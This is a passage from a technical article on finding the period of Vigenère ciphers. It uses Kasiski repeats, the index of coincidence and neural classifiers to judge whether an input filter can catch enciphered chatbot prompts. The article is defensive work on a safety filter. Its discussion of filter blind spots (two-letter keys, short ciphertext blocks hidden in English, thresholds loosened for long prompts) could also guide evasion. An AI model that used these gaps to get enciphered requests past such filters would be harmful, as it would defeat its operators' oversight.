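|---|---|---|---|
| LFWKIMJC | 0, 72, 144 | 72 | THEREARE each time |
| WMLA | 108, 182 | 74 | EOTH, ETHO |
| VMQ | 99, 165 | 66 | CIE, CIE |
| ISW | 11, 47 | 36 | WAY, WAY |
| DAV | 163, 199 | 36 | FIC, FIC |
| KMK | 28, 60 | 32 | GAS, SOS |
| MJC | 5, 35 | 30 | ARE, ARE |

A cryptanalyst would not have the last column. All six different distances are divisible by 2, and four are divisible by both 3 and 6. The university's tutorial rules out 2 as too short for a practical keyword, which leaves 3 and 6. An analyst who also suspects that 74 and 32 are accidental can discard them and take the greatest common divisor of the other four distances, which is 6, the correct period.

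The choice isn't always so easy. When the tutorial enciphers the same text with a second keyword, COMPUTER, the distances are 72, 78, 148, 16 and 81, and three of the five come from chance repetitions. The numbers 3 and 4 each divide three of the distances, while the true period, 8, divides only two.

### Causal and accidental repeats

Repeats that come from the plaintext are called causal. If a word occurs twice at a distance that is a multiple of the period, the same key letters encrypt both occurrences and produce the same ciphertext. At other distances the key letters usually differ, and the repeat disappears. Hoare's text contains "deficiencies" twice, 70 letters apart. Since 70 is not a multiple of the period, 6, one becomes BWYMOACFVMQK and the other PWDAVMQFAAXW.

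Different plaintexts can also produce the same ciphertext when the differences between their letters happen to cancel the differences between the key letters. With the keyword ION, for example, THE becomes BVR if it starts under the I, and NIJ becomes BVR if it starts under the O. The distance between two such groups can't be used to find the period.

To estimate how common these accidents are, treat the ciphertext as random letters. A text of $N$ letters has about $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of places where a group could start, and two random groups of three match with probability $1/26^3$, or 1 in 17,576. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore about

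$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} \times \frac{1}{26^3}$$

This comes to 0.3 for 100 letters, 2.6 for 300 and 7 for 500. Pommerening (1999), in *Das Geburtstagsphänomen*, treats the question as a version of the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that two people in a room share a birthday. He calculates the probability of at least one accidental repeat:

| Text length | Group of 3 | Group of 4 | Group of 5 |
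|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 24.6% | 1.1% | 0.04% |
| 300 letters | 92.3% | 9.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 letters | almost 100% | 66.5% | 4.1% |

His rule of thumb is that an accidental repeat of $t$ letters is unlikely in texts shorter than $26^{t/2}$ letters. That is about 130 letters for groups of three, 680 for groups of four and 3,400 for groups of five. Pommerening (2006) calls accidental repeats "rather unlikely" in the abstract of a later paper, *Kasiski's Test*. For groups of three, that is true only of short texts.

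Long repeats are much stronger evidence. Pommerening's *Analysis of Periods after Kasiski* (1999) describes a case from the First World War, when the Royal Navy used a Vigenère-type cipher with a key of decimal digits. Ludwig Föppl, a mathematician serving as a radio operator in the German army, noticed that an 18-letter group kept recurring in British messages. He correctly guessed that it stood for "What is your position?" before he knew what type of cipher it was.

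### Measuring the columns

The column-wise index uses more of the text than the Kasiski examination does. Choose a width $w$, write the text in rows of $w$ letters, compute the index of coincidence of each column, and take the average:

$$\bar{I}_w = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=1}^{w} I(\text{column } j)$$

If $w$ is the period or a multiple of it, each column has a single shift and the average should be near the value for English. At other widths the columns mix several shifts. For a long English text and a keyword of $d$ different letters, a column contains $d/\gcd(w,d)$ shifts in equal shares, where gcd stands for the greatest common divisor. The expected value is therefore

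$$0.0385 + 0.0282 \times \frac{\gcd(w,d)}{d}$$

With a period of 6, this gives 0.043 at widths 1 and 5, 0.048 at widths 2 and 4, 0.053 at width 3 and 0.067 at width 6. A partial rise at one width can therefore indicate a longer period.

Here are the normalised scores for a 130-letter telegram in English about moving a meeting from a bridge to an underpass, enciphered with the keyword EVERY:

| Width | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
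|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 2.07 |

The undivided text scores 1.12, not far from the 1.00 of random letters. The score rises to 1.82 at width 5 and 2.07 at width 10. Each column has a single shift at both widths, so the expected score is the same, but the columns at width 10 have only 13 letters each, so the result varies more. Choosing the highest score here would give width 10, twice the true period.

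The Kasiski examination also gives a period of 10 for this text instead of 5. Only two three-letter groups repeat, at distances of 30 and 40, whose greatest common divisor is 10. The telegram contains "bridge", "meeting" and "change" twice each, but at distances of 69, 98 and 117, which are not multiples of 5, so these repeats don't appear in the ciphertext. The error would do a codebreaker little harm, because solving ten columns instead of five would produce the keyword EVERYEVERY.

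Longer texts give a clearer result. In *Sinkov's Test for the Period*, Pommerening computes the column-wise index for the German ciphertext mentioned earlier, which has just over 1,100 letters. The index is 0.0829 at width 7 and 0.0839 at width 14, but stays between 0.0419 and 0.0444 at the other widths up to 18.

A related method, autocoincidence, compares the text with a shifted copy of itself and counts the positions where the letters match. Pommerening applies it to the same ciphertext in *Autoincidence of a Text*. At shifts of 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35, between 6.1% and 8.8% of the letters match, compared with 2.7% to 4.8% at the other shifts up to 36. He points out that this method also uses repeats of one or two letters, which Kasiski's ignores.

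All three methods use the same evidence, matches between letters a fixed distance apart. Two letters are in the same column exactly when the distance between them is a multiple of the width. The column-wise index therefore combines the matches at shifts of $w$, $2w$, $3w$ and so on, while the Kasiski examination uses only runs of at least three matches.

Pommerening also tries the methods on the 148-letter English ciphertext with a period of 20, which he calls a more realistic test. No group of three letters repeats. Sixteen pairs of letters repeat, about as many as random text would have. The highest autocoincidence is at a shift of 28, and the column-wise index is highest at widths 30, 36, 12 and 20, in that order.

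Pommerening ranked the true period first only after scoring each candidate on several criteria at once. The number of repeated pairs was no different from that in random letters, but the distances between them helped, because six of the 16 were multiples of 20 and chance alone would produce fewer than one.

### How often the estimates are right

Millichap and Yau (2023), in *An Artificial Neural Network Approach to Finding the Key Length*, compared several methods on Vigenère texts. They cut English books from Project Gutenberg into pieces of 200 to 500 letters and enciphered them with keys of 3 to 25 letters. Some keys were English words or phrases and others were random strings. They trained a neural network on 332,605 texts and tested it on another 58,695.

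The older methods were the formula that estimates the period from the overall index and three versions of the "twist", which measures how uneven the letter counts are in each column. A column's twist is the combined share of its 13 most common letters minus that of the other 13. English scores higher than random letters. The basic method averages the twists of the columns at each width and picks the width with the highest average.

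This tends to pick a multiple of the period, because dividing columns into smaller ones makes their letter counts look more uneven. Millichap, Yau and colleagues proved in *Modifying Twist Algorithms for Determining the Key Length of a Vigenère Cipher* (2023) that the score can't fall when the columns divide evenly, and found the same in about 100,000 other cases. Twist+ therefore subtracts the average score of all smaller widths, and twist++ subtracts the average score of the two neighbouring widths. Twist+ still tends to err towards multiples, while twist++ errs towards divisors. On 4,000 texts of 200 letters with a key of eight, twist++ was wrong 721 times, and about 92% of those wrong answers were four.

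These are the shares of texts for which each method found the exact key length:

| Method | 200–299 letters | 300–399 letters | 400–500 letters | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index formula | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Twist | 16.1% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 22.4% |
| Twist+ | 47.3% | 71.7% | 79.4% | 66.2% |
| Twist++ | 42.3% | 65.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Neural network | 75.1% | 94.6% | 97.9% | 89.2% |

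Picking one of the 23 possible lengths at random would be right 4.3% of the time, so the index formula is only slightly better than guessing. The neural network combined the index, the twist scores and several other measures. Nobody seems to have published a more accurate method since. Millichap and Yau point out that the figures for twist+ and the network may be slightly too high for long keys, because they tested only widths they knew to be possible.

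Kasiski's distances did not help the network. Millichap and Yau gave it the five most common distances between repeated groups and the number of times each occurred. When they removed these inputs, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.3%. The final network kept a yes-or-no input for whether the text had any repeated groups.

They found this surprising, since 99% of the texts had at least one repeated group of three. They suggest that choosing between the period, its factors and its multiples takes an extra step of reasoning. But the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because by Pommerening's calculation about 93% of random texts of these lengths would also have such a repeat.

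### Finding a period is not the same as finding a cipher

All 58,695 test texts were Vigenère ciphertexts. The network has 23 outputs, one for each key length from 3 to 25, and none for "not a cipher", so it would assign a key length to unencrypted text too. The other methods have the same limitation when used to pick the best width, since some width always scores highest.

This is a drawback for an input filter, though not for a codebreaker with an intercepted message. In his list of problems for language statistics, Pommerening asks first whether a ciphertext is periodic and then what its period is. Even in the first question, he assumes that the text is a ciphertext, but a filter's input may not be.

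Plain English has more repeats than its Vigenère ciphertext, so a filter can't detect the ciphertext by flagging texts with many repeats. Pommerening's *Analysis of Periods after Kasiski* explains why the ciphertext has fewer. If a group occurs $k$ times in the plaintext and the period is $d$, only about $k/d$ of those occurrences start under any given key letter, so most of the matches disappear.

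The plaintext of Hoare's remark, for example, contains 83 pairs of matching three-letter groups, counting overlapping groups separately. The ciphertext under the key SYSTEM has 31, and random text of the same length would have about one. The cipher preserves the 28 plaintext pairs separated by a multiple of 6 letters, destroys the other 55 and adds three by chance.

A high count is therefore more typical of ordinary writing than of ciphertext. A low count isn't useful either, because short prompts and lists of random codes also have few repeats. Turing (2015) begins his wartime *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* with the need to know how often plain language repeats before putting a value on any repeat. The useful measure for a filter would be the share of repeats whose distances have a common factor, which is 28 out of 31 in the ciphertext and 28 out of 83 in the plaintext.

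### A joint signature

The column-wise index offers a more practical test if the filter compares it with the index of the whole text:

| Text | Index of the whole text | Column-wise index |
|---|---|---|
| English, plain or under one substitution | high | high at every width |
| Random letters | low | low at every width |
| Vigenère | low | high at the period and its multiples |

The signature of a Vigenère cipher is a low overall index that rises sharply when the text is split into columns of one particular width. Neither part is enough alone, because random letters also have a low overall index and ordinary English has a high column-wise index at any width.

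*ACA Reference Statistics*, a Bion's Gadgets web page for hobbyists who solve ciphers, already lists both the index of coincidence of the whole text and the highest column-wise index at widths from 1 to 15. It uses these and seven other statistics to help readers identify a cipher's type.

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter flags a text if its normalised index is below 1.3 and its score at some width up to 15 is above 1.6. It would flag the telegram, which scores 1.12 overall and 2.07 at its best width, and Pommerening's long German ciphertext, which scores 1.15 and 2.18. It would miss his 148-letter text, which scores 1.00 overall but only 1.54 at its best width. Extending the search to width 40 would catch that text, but only because it scores 1.62 at width 30, which is not a multiple of the text's period.

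Trying more widths also gives random-looking text more chances to reach the limit by accident, as trying 25 shifts did for Caesar ciphers. The signature is also weaker for very short keywords. A two-letter keyword lowers the normalised index only to about 1.36, so the first condition would miss it. Repeated key letters make the second condition less clear. Under BANANA, for example, every other letter has the same shift, which already produces a large rise at width 2. Even a clear rise doesn't prove encipherment, since tables and code can also have a regular column structure.

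The columns also have to line up with the key. If the key advanced over spaces as well as letters, a filter that deletes the spaces will put letters with different shifts in the same column. A careful designer would therefore compute the scores both with and without counting spaces as positions.

Researchers have also trained classifiers on many such statistics at once. In *A Massive Machine-Learning Approach For Classical Cipher Type Detection Using Feature Engineering*, Leierzopf, Kopal and colleagues sorted 100-letter texts into 56 classes, 55 cipher types plus plaintext. The classifiers' inputs included the index of coincidence, autocorrelation, chi-squared and repeated groups, and the best model classified 80.24% of the texts correctly. The researchers mention earlier studies that had trouble telling Vigenère from the Hill cipher, which enciphers blocks of letters using matrix multiplication.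 That confusion would be acceptable in an input filter, because both answers mean the text is enciphered.

Bastian and colleagues tested a later version of the classifier in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 8th International Conference on Historical Cryptology* (Antal and Marák, 2025). This version had 61 classes, including five cipher machines from the Second World War, and its accuracy was 75.82%. It identified the right group of related types 93.52% of the time. A 2024 version of ChatGPT 4o identified the exact type in 19.3% of cases when given a prompt that described the types and included samples.

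These studies are closer to a filter's task than the key-length experiments, because "plaintext" is a possible answer. But their overall accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. If all 56 classes are equally common, a classifier that labelled every plaintext as a cipher would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. The plaintexts also came from English books, whereas people type a mixture of languages, code and data into a chatbot.

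## How much text the tests need

The index of coincidence varies more among short texts than among long ones. A filter's threshold has to allow for that variation, and below a certain length no threshold works well.

### Sampling error in the index

Suppose that each letter of a text is an independent draw, with probability $p_i$ for letter $i$. The variance of the index, meaning its average squared distance from the expected value, is then

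$$\mathrm{Var}(I) = \frac{4(N-2)\left(\sum p_i^3 - \left(\sum p_i^2\right)^2\right) + 2\left(\sum p_i^2 - \left(\sum p_i^2\right)^2\right)}{N(N-1)}$$

The formula comes from ecology, where the index of coincidence is called Simpson's index and gives the probability that two randomly chosen animals belong to the same species. Simpson published the formula in *Nature* in 1949. Tiffeau-Mayer derives it again in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index* (2023) and uses the index to compare living and dead molluscs on the Mediterranean sea floor.

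The two terms in the numerator have different causes. The first exists because some letters are more common than others. A text that happens to have a few extra Es gains many matches, while a few extra Vs add hardly any. This term is zero when all letters are equally likely. The second is counting noise, which affects every text because matches are fairly rare. After division by $N(N-1)$, the first term shrinks roughly as $1/N$ and the second as $1/N^2$. For English, they are about equal at 31 letters.

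With the English letter frequencies in Crypto Museum's *Friedman test*, $\sum p_i^2$ is 0.0656 and $\sum p_i^3$ is 0.00536. For 100 letters, the numerator is 4 × 98 × 0.00106 + 2 × 0.0613, or 0.538. Dividing by 9,900 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.0074. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Text length | English: expected index 0.0656 | Even letters: expected index 0.0385 |
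|---|---|---|
| 30 letters | ± 0.0167 | ± 0.0092 |
| 100 letters | ± 0.0074 | ± 0.0027 |
| 400 letters | ± 0.0034 | ± 0.0007 |

The expected index of coincidence is 0.027 higher for English than for evenly distributed letters. At 100 letters, that difference is almost four standard deviations of the index for English, but at 30 letters it is only 1.6. Thirty letters make 435 pairs. About 17 of those pairs match, give or take 4, if the letters are evenly distributed, and about 29 match, give or take 7, in English.

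### Simulations with 100 and 26 letters

The formula assumes independent letters, which real text doesn't have. Pommerening, in *Language Statistics*, leaves out the exact variance and measures the scatter instead. His English pieces come from Robert W. Chambers's novel *The Fighting Chance*, and he compares them with random letters. Each column describes 2,000 texts:

| Index | English, 100 letters | Random, 100 letters | English, 26 letters | Random, 26 letters |
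|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.0481 | 0.0331 | 0.0227 | 0.0154 |
| 5% of texts are below | 0.0549 | 0.0360 | 0.0400 | 0.0246 |
| Median | 0.0634 | 0.0398 | 0.0585 | 0.0400 |
| 5% of texts are above | 0.0750 | 0.0451 | 0.0892 | 0.0585 |
| Highest | 0.0913 | 0.0525 | 0.1385 | 0.0954 |
| Standard deviation | 0.0063 | 0.0028 | 0.0154 | 0.0112 |

At 100 letters, a filter that flagged every text scoring below 0.0473 would have caught 99% of the random texts and none of the English ones, the lowest of which scored 0.0481. Ganesan and Sherman also found that the index does well at distinguishing random letters from English.

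At 26 letters, the scores of English and random texts overlap badly. A threshold of 0.0585 catches 95% of the random texts but flags about half of the English. Lowering it to 0.0400 reduces the false alarm rate to about 5%, but the filter then misses about half of the random texts. Pommerening still says that the method works "fairly well" at this length, but he has in mind a codebreaker who is testing possible solutions to a rotor machine and can check doubtful cases by other means. Most operators of an input filter could not accept either threshold.

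Two details of the simulation affect the threshold. The index varies less across English texts than the formula predicts (0.0063 instead of 0.0074 at 100 letters), probably because common letters are spaced more regularly in real words than they would be by chance. The random texts average 0.0401, although Pommerening proves that the mean over all possible texts is exactly 1/26, or 0.0385. With 2,000 texts, that gap is far too large to be chance, so his random letters must have been slightly unevenly distributed. With evenly distributed letters, the 1% threshold would be about 0.046.

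There were no false alarms in 2,000 pieces, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. All the pieces also come from one novel, so the rate may be different for other texts.

### Short keywords

Pommerening compares English with random letters. Vigenère text with a short keyword lies between the two, so the 99% figure is too optimistic for it. The hit rate for 100-letter texts can be estimated from the expected index for each period, with the variance formula applied to the mixed alphabet and a bell curve assumed for the scatter:

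| Period | Expected index | Standard deviation | Flagged below 0.0473 | Flagged below 0.0549 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0525 | 0.0053 | about 16% | about 67% |
| 5 | 0.0439 | 0.0041 | about 80% | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.0411 | 0.0035 | about 96% | almost 100% |

These figures are rough because the expected values assume an English index of 0.0667, whereas Pommerening's 100-letter pieces average 0.0639. Correcting for this difference would raise the first hit rate for a two-letter keyword to between 20% and 25% and change the others much less. The higher threshold detects far more of the short keywords, but it also flags 5% of his English pieces.

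Long keywords are easy to detect this way, even when their period is hard to find. Pommerening's 148-letter ciphertext, whose most likely period is 20, has an overall index of 0.0386, far below either threshold.

The column-wise index needs more text than the index of the whole message, because it uses only pairs of letters in the same column. Splitting 100 letters into ten columns of ten leaves 450 of the 4,950 pairs, about as many as in 30 undivided letters, and the result is almost as noisy as it would be for a text that short. At the correct width the average should be 0.066, give or take 0.013, while random letters give 0.0385, give or take 0.009. If a filter required a normalised score above 1.6, the correct width would pass only about 60% of the time. The published accuracy figures for finding the key length don't cover texts this short, since Millichap and Yau used none under 200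 letters.

A Caesar shift needs the least text: the 42 letters of the train sentence were enough to identify ROT13.

### Naming the cipher from 100 letters

The best evidence of how accurately a classifier can identify ciphers from 100 letters, using every available statistic, comes from the Neural Cipher Identifier, the software behind the 56-class experiment described earlier. In a follow-up, *Detection of Classical Cipher Types with Feature-Learning Approaches* (2021), Leierzopf, Mikhalev and colleagues combined five models. Three used statistics designed by cryptanalysts, while the other two, a Transformer and an older type of network for sequences, used only the raw letters. On 10 million texts of 100 characters, the combination correctly identified which of 55 classical ciphers had been used, or that the text was plaintext, 82.78% of the time. The best single model, which used the designed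 statistics, reached 78.31%, and the Transformer reached 72.33%.

Deciding whether a text is enciphered is much easier than choosing among 56 answers, so 100 letters are often enough. The conditions were favourable, though, because the plaintexts came from English books and the software removed everything except the 26 letters before enciphering them.

Bastian, Esslinger and colleagues explain in *Enhancing Classical Cipher Type Detection* (2025) that 100 characters had proved useful in earlier work, and that much shorter ciphertexts contain too little information for a clear identification. The length was not chosen through systematic tests. According to Leierzopf and colleagues, the American Cryptogram Association, the hobbyists' society whose list of ciphers the software uses, gives a range of 40 to 220 characters for breaking those ciphers. One earlier study reported 99.6% accuracy on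 eleven classes, but with ciphertexts of a million characters, about the length of a 500-page book.

Bastian and colleagues also tested whether general language models could do the job from a prompt. They used Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and the August 2024 version of ChatGPT 4o, and tried three ways of asking:

| Method | Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT 4o |
|---|---|---|
| Choose from all 61 types | 9.2% | 19.3% |
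| Choose from 12 groups of similar types | 43.3% | 46.7% |
| Answer yes or no for each group, then choose | 53.3% | 58.3% |

Comparing these figures with the specialised software's 93.52% for groups is not quite fair, because its test texts had between 100 and 1,000 characters, while the language models received only 100. Giving the language models 200 or 1,000 characters didn't improve their results. Their tokenizers split ciphertext into pieces of little more than one letter, so prompts with 1,000-character samples reached up to 650,000 tokens.

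These results describe models from 2024 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The Copilot system in the University of Ottawa's 2026 lecture named the cipher and solved a Vigenère text without its key.

### How long prompts are

Public chat logs suggest that many prompts have fewer than 100 letters. In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20,680 English prompts from WildChat, a public archive of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. The median length was 98 characters and the mean was 187, including spaces and punctuation. The train sentence has 42 letters in 52 characters. At that ratio, 100 letters take up about 124 characters, so fewer than half of these prompts would reach 100 letters.

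Estimating the share more exactly requires an assumption about how the lengths are distributed. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of large values, fits well. With the published median and mean, it has a standard deviation of about 304 characters, close to the actual 312. On that curve, roughly 40% of the prompts have at least 100 letters and 80% have at least 30. The sample isn't fully representative, because Patel and colleagues took only the first message of each conversation, left out prompts over 2,000 characters, and included only people with at least 20 suitable prompts.

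Figures from other collections are quite different. *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of language models' answers, measured prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. The median prompt had about 65 tokens, or some 200 letters at around four characters per token, so well over half would reach 100 letters. The top 5% had more than 1,400 tokens, and the longest had 161,306. The sample may overrepresent long prompts, since people may be more likely to share long, elaborate conversations.

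Prompts that researchers write to test safety can be much shorter. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, with a median of 42 characters and a maximum of 103, so hardly any can contain 100 letters. A Vigenère cipher doesn't change the number of letters, so enciphered requests of this length would fall in the range where the index is least reliable.

An operator could get more text by combining a user's messages. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected conversations from 1,058 recruited participants. The median conversation had eight turns, counting both sides, and only a quarter of the users' messages were first requests. But if only one message is enciphered, combining it with plain ones will hide much of its effect on the index.

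### Ciphertext inside a longer prompt

A single prompt can have the same problem. Suppose that it has 700 letters, of which 105, or 15%, are Vigenère ciphertext with a long keyword and the rest are plain English. The English contributes the square of its share, so the expected index is about

$$0.0385 + 0.85^2 \times 0.0282 = 0.059$$

That is far from the threshold of 0.0473. Among Pommerening's 100-letter English pieces, almost a quarter score 0.059 or lower. For 700 letters of English, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.0025, so 0.059 would be about three standard deviations below average. A filter could therefore raise its threshold for longer texts. However, the formula covers only chance variation, and a list of names or a passage about one unusual word could move the index just as far.

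A sliding window avoids the dilution. The filter computes the index of letters 1 to 100, then of letters 11 to 110, and so on through the prompt. A window that lies entirely within the ciphertext has an expected index of about 0.04, however much English surrounds the ciphertext. Moving the window takes little computation, because the filter only updates the sum $\sum n_i(n_i-1)$. The sum falls by $2(n-1)$ when a letter that occurs $n$ times leaves the window, and rises by $2m$ when a letter that already occurs $m$ times enters.

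The block still has to be long enough. If it has only 50 letters, even a 100-letter window that contains all of it is half English. Such a window has an expected index of about 0.046, and more than a third of the time it will score above the threshold of 0.0473 and miss the block. At steps of ten letters, five or six windows contain the whole block, so the filter will miss it less often than a single window would. But these windows share at least half of their letters, so they tend to miss it together. A shorter window would contain less English, but its index would scatter more, which is what made 26 letters so unreliable.

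More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a prompt is cut into separate windows of 100 letters, and each has the same independent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

| Prompt length | Windows | 0.1% per window | 1% per window | 5% per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 letters | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 500 letters | 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 1,000 letters | 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
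| 2,000 letters | 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

A ShareGPT prompt of 1,400 tokens has perhaps 4,500 letters, or 45 windows of 100 letters. With a 1% false alarm rate per window, the filter would wrongly flag more than a third of such prompts. The problem is worse with short windows. If each window has 26 letters and a 5% false alarm rate, a 1,000-letter prompt has 38 windows and an 86% chance of a false alarm. False alarms accumulate in the same way when the filter scores windows by their tokens.

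Overlapping windows make it less likely that a block of ciphertext is split awkwardly between two windows, but they add chances of error. At steps of ten letters, a 1,000-letter prompt has 91 windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their letters, so their false alarms tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the prompt is less than 91 times the chance for one window. To be certain of keeping that chance below 1%, a designer would need a false alarm rate of about one in 9,100 for each window. Pommerening's 2,000 pieces are too few to set a threshold for that rate.

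The threshold would probably have to be below 0.0473, which would reduce the hit rate. At a threshold of 0.045, for example, the estimated hit rate for a single 100-letter window falls from 80% to about 60% for a period of 5, and from 16% to 8% for a period of 2.

Cutting the prompt at its paragraph breaks would produce fewer pieces, and a block of ciphertext on its own lines would stay in one piece. But the pieces would vary in length, so the filter would need a separate threshold for each length. It would also have to treat the shortest pieces as undecided, since a 26-letter paragraph with an index of 0.04 could easily be English.

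## False alarms on other languages, code and data

The figures so far compare ciphertext with English prose or random letters. People also send chatbots Spanish, Russian, Python, log files and encryption keys. Published index values are easy to find for languages but scarce for code and data, so most of the code and data values below are calculated from stated assumptions.

### Languages in the Latin alphabet

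William Friedman and Lambros Callimahos listed normalised index values for several languages in their textbook *Military Cryptanalytics*. Dividing by 26 puts them on the same scale as the raw values in dCode's *Index of Coincidence* and EverCrack's *Cipher Language Identification Tool*, two web pages for codebreaking hobbyists:

| Language | Normalised | Divided by 26 | dCode | EverCrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
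| English | 1.73 | 0.0665 | 0.0667 | 0.0669 |
| French | 2.02 | 0.0777 | 0.0778 | 0.0746 |
| German | 2.05 | 0.0788 | 0.0762 | 0.0767 |
| Italian | 1.94 | 0.0746 | 0.0738 | 0.0733 |
| Spanish | 1.94 | 0.0746 | 0.0770 | 0.0766 |
| Portuguese | 1.94 | 0.0746 | – | 0.0745 |
| Dutch | – | – | – | 0.0798 |
| Swedish | – | – | – | 0.0645 |

An alarm for low values should therefore go off less often on French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Dutch than on English. Swedish has a slightly lower index than English, by only about a third of the standard deviation for 100 letters.

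Mixed-language prompts, such as a request to translate a paragraph, are also fairly unlikely to cause false alarms. Pommerening calculates that a letter from an English text and a letter from a German one match with probability 0.0664, about the same as for two letters of English. A prompt that is half English and half German therefore has an expected index of about 0.069. Half English and half Caesar-shifted English gave only about 0.050, because the shift changes which letters are common, while English and German mostly share their common letters.

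The higher values make some ciphertext harder to detect. A 100-letter German text enciphered with a two-letter Vigenère key has an expected index of about 0.057, compared with 0.0525 for English, so a threshold set for English would miss more of the German ciphertexts.

A filter can't avoid false alarms on other languages by first using the index to identify the language. EverCrack identifies languages this way, picking the one whose index is closest to the text's, but its values for German and Spanish differ by only 0.00005. If the index varies as much from text to text in those languages as it does in English, a filter would need several million letters to tell them apart this way.

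### Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese

A filter that keeps only the letters A to Z removes every letter of a Russian prompt, leaving nothing to count. A filter that keeps letters from every alphabet needs different reference values.

Russian has 33 letters, so evenly distributed Russian letters have an index of 1/33, or 0.030. Friedman and Callimahos give a normalised value of 1.76 for Russian. Dividing that by 33 gives 0.053, close to the 0.0529 that dCode lists, while dividing by 26 would wrongly give 0.068, about the same as English. Plain Russian is therefore nearer to the English alarm thresholds than any language in the table. It would usually stay above a threshold of 0.0473, but a threshold of 0.0549, which flags about 5% of 100-letter pieces of English, would flag more than half of Russian ones.

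Arabic has 28 letters, so its index of coincidence would be 0.036 if all the letters were equally frequent. Writers normally leave out the short vowels, which changes which symbols are common, so the English value can't be used to predict the index for plain Arabic.

Chinese is the extreme case because ordinary writing uses thousands of characters. If the most common character makes up 4% of a text and no other makes up more than 2%, the expected index can't exceed 0.04² + 0.96 × 0.02, or about 0.021. Any threshold designed for English would flag almost every Chinese prompt of reasonable length.

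A filter can avoid these mistakes by first identifying the script from its character codes, since each script has its own range. It then needs a threshold for each script, measured on real text, or it can return no verdict.

### The shift search on other languages

The search for a Caesar shift compares letter counts with English frequencies, so it can falsely flag text in another language even when the text's index of coincidence is high. The result depends on whether the language's common letters are the same as those of English.

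German fits English letter frequencies well. If a filter scores each shift by multiplying the text's letter shares by English frequencies and adding the products, German at shift 0 averages 0.0664, slightly more than the 0.0653 that English gets in Pommerening's calculation. Spanish can also fit well. The Spanish version of Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins "Todos los seres humanos nacen libres e iguales en dignidad y derechos". Using Michigan Technological University's list of English frequencies, those 58 letters have a chi-squared score of 21 at shift 0, well below the limit of 50 used earlier.

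Q is about nine times as common in French as in English. LANAKI (1996), in *Classical Cryptography Course*, counted 616 Qs in 55,758 letters of French, or 1.1%. In 100 letters of French, Q alone adds about 17 points to the chi-squared score on average, compared with one point in English. A few words such as "que" and "quelque" could push ordinary French past the limit at shift 0. But the filter raises a false alarm only if another shift also fits English well, which is much less likely. Requiring both conditions prevents most of the errors, as with the Polish sentence.

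### Source code, keys and sequences

Programs use English words for their commands and often for their variables too. Here is a short piece of Python that averages a column of prices:

```
for row in table:
    total = total + row.price
    count = count + 1
print(total / count)
```

Removing the spaces, digits and symbols leaves 56 letters with an index of 0.090. This is higher than for typical English because the program repeats "total" and "count" three times each. The sample is too short to represent code in general, but programs normally repeat names, which raises the index and makes a false alarm less likely.

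Minified scripts could fall just below the threshold of 0.0473. Minifying a web script shortens its variable names, often to single letters, so that pages load faster. If half of the remaining letters come from English words and half are one-letter names spread evenly over the alphabet, the index exceeds that of evenly spread letters by only a quarter as much as ordinary English does, which gives an expected value of about 0.046. Real minifiers use some names more than others, which would raise the index.

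For data, the result depends mostly on how many different symbols are in use:

| Input | What the filter counts | Expected index |
|---|---|---|
| Random hexadecimal | letters a to f | 0.167 |
| Random hexadecimal | all 16 symbols | 0.0625 |
| Base64 of a compressed image or a key | letters, ignoring case | 0.0385 |
| Random codes using all 26 letters | letters | 0.0385 |
| Random codes without I and O | letters | 0.042 |
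| Protein sequence | 20 letters | at least 0.050 |
| DNA sequence | 4 letters | at least 0.25 |

The first two rows both describe hexadecimal, which writes computer data with ten digits and six letters. If the filter drops the digits, two random letters match one time in six. If it keeps them, hexadecimal scores almost the same as English. Hexadecimal doesn't set off a low-index alarm in either case. DNA sequences will always pass too, and protein sequences, which use one letter for each amino acid, should pass most of the time.

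Base64 and random codes cause the false alarms that are hardest to avoid. Once the filter ignores case and drops the digits, Base64 of random data is indistinguishable from random letters. A threshold that catches 99% of random text at 100 letters will also flag about 99% of encryption keys and embedded images of that length. For example, someone who pastes a web page to ask why its menu is broken may include a small icon encoded in Base64, which a sliding window will flag.

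The shift search does not have this weakness. In 100 random letters, J, Q, X and Z together should appear about 15 times, but in 100 letters of English they appear less than once on average. Those four letters alone add about 600 points to the average chi-squared score at any shift, so a key or an image will almost never look like shifted English.

### Tables, logs and loops

Computer-generated text often repeats itself at regular distances, the pattern the Kasiski examination detects. Suppose a server log has one line for each nightly backup, and every line contains the words "INFO backup finished" after the time. The filter drops the digits and keeps 18 letters per line. Every repeated group recurs at a multiple of 18, so all the distances share a common factor, compared with only 28 of 31 distances in the Vigenère text of Hoare's remark.

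The Python example above would also produce a false alarm in the Kasiski examination. Its repeated groups are TOTAL, COUNT, ROW, PRI (from "price" and "print") and INT. Five of the seven distances between successive occurrences are multiples of 5, so an analyst who mistook the text for ciphertext would conclude that the keyword had five letters.

The joint signature also requires a low overall index, which removes both false alarms. Ten lines of the backup log have an index of 0.081, far above the threshold.

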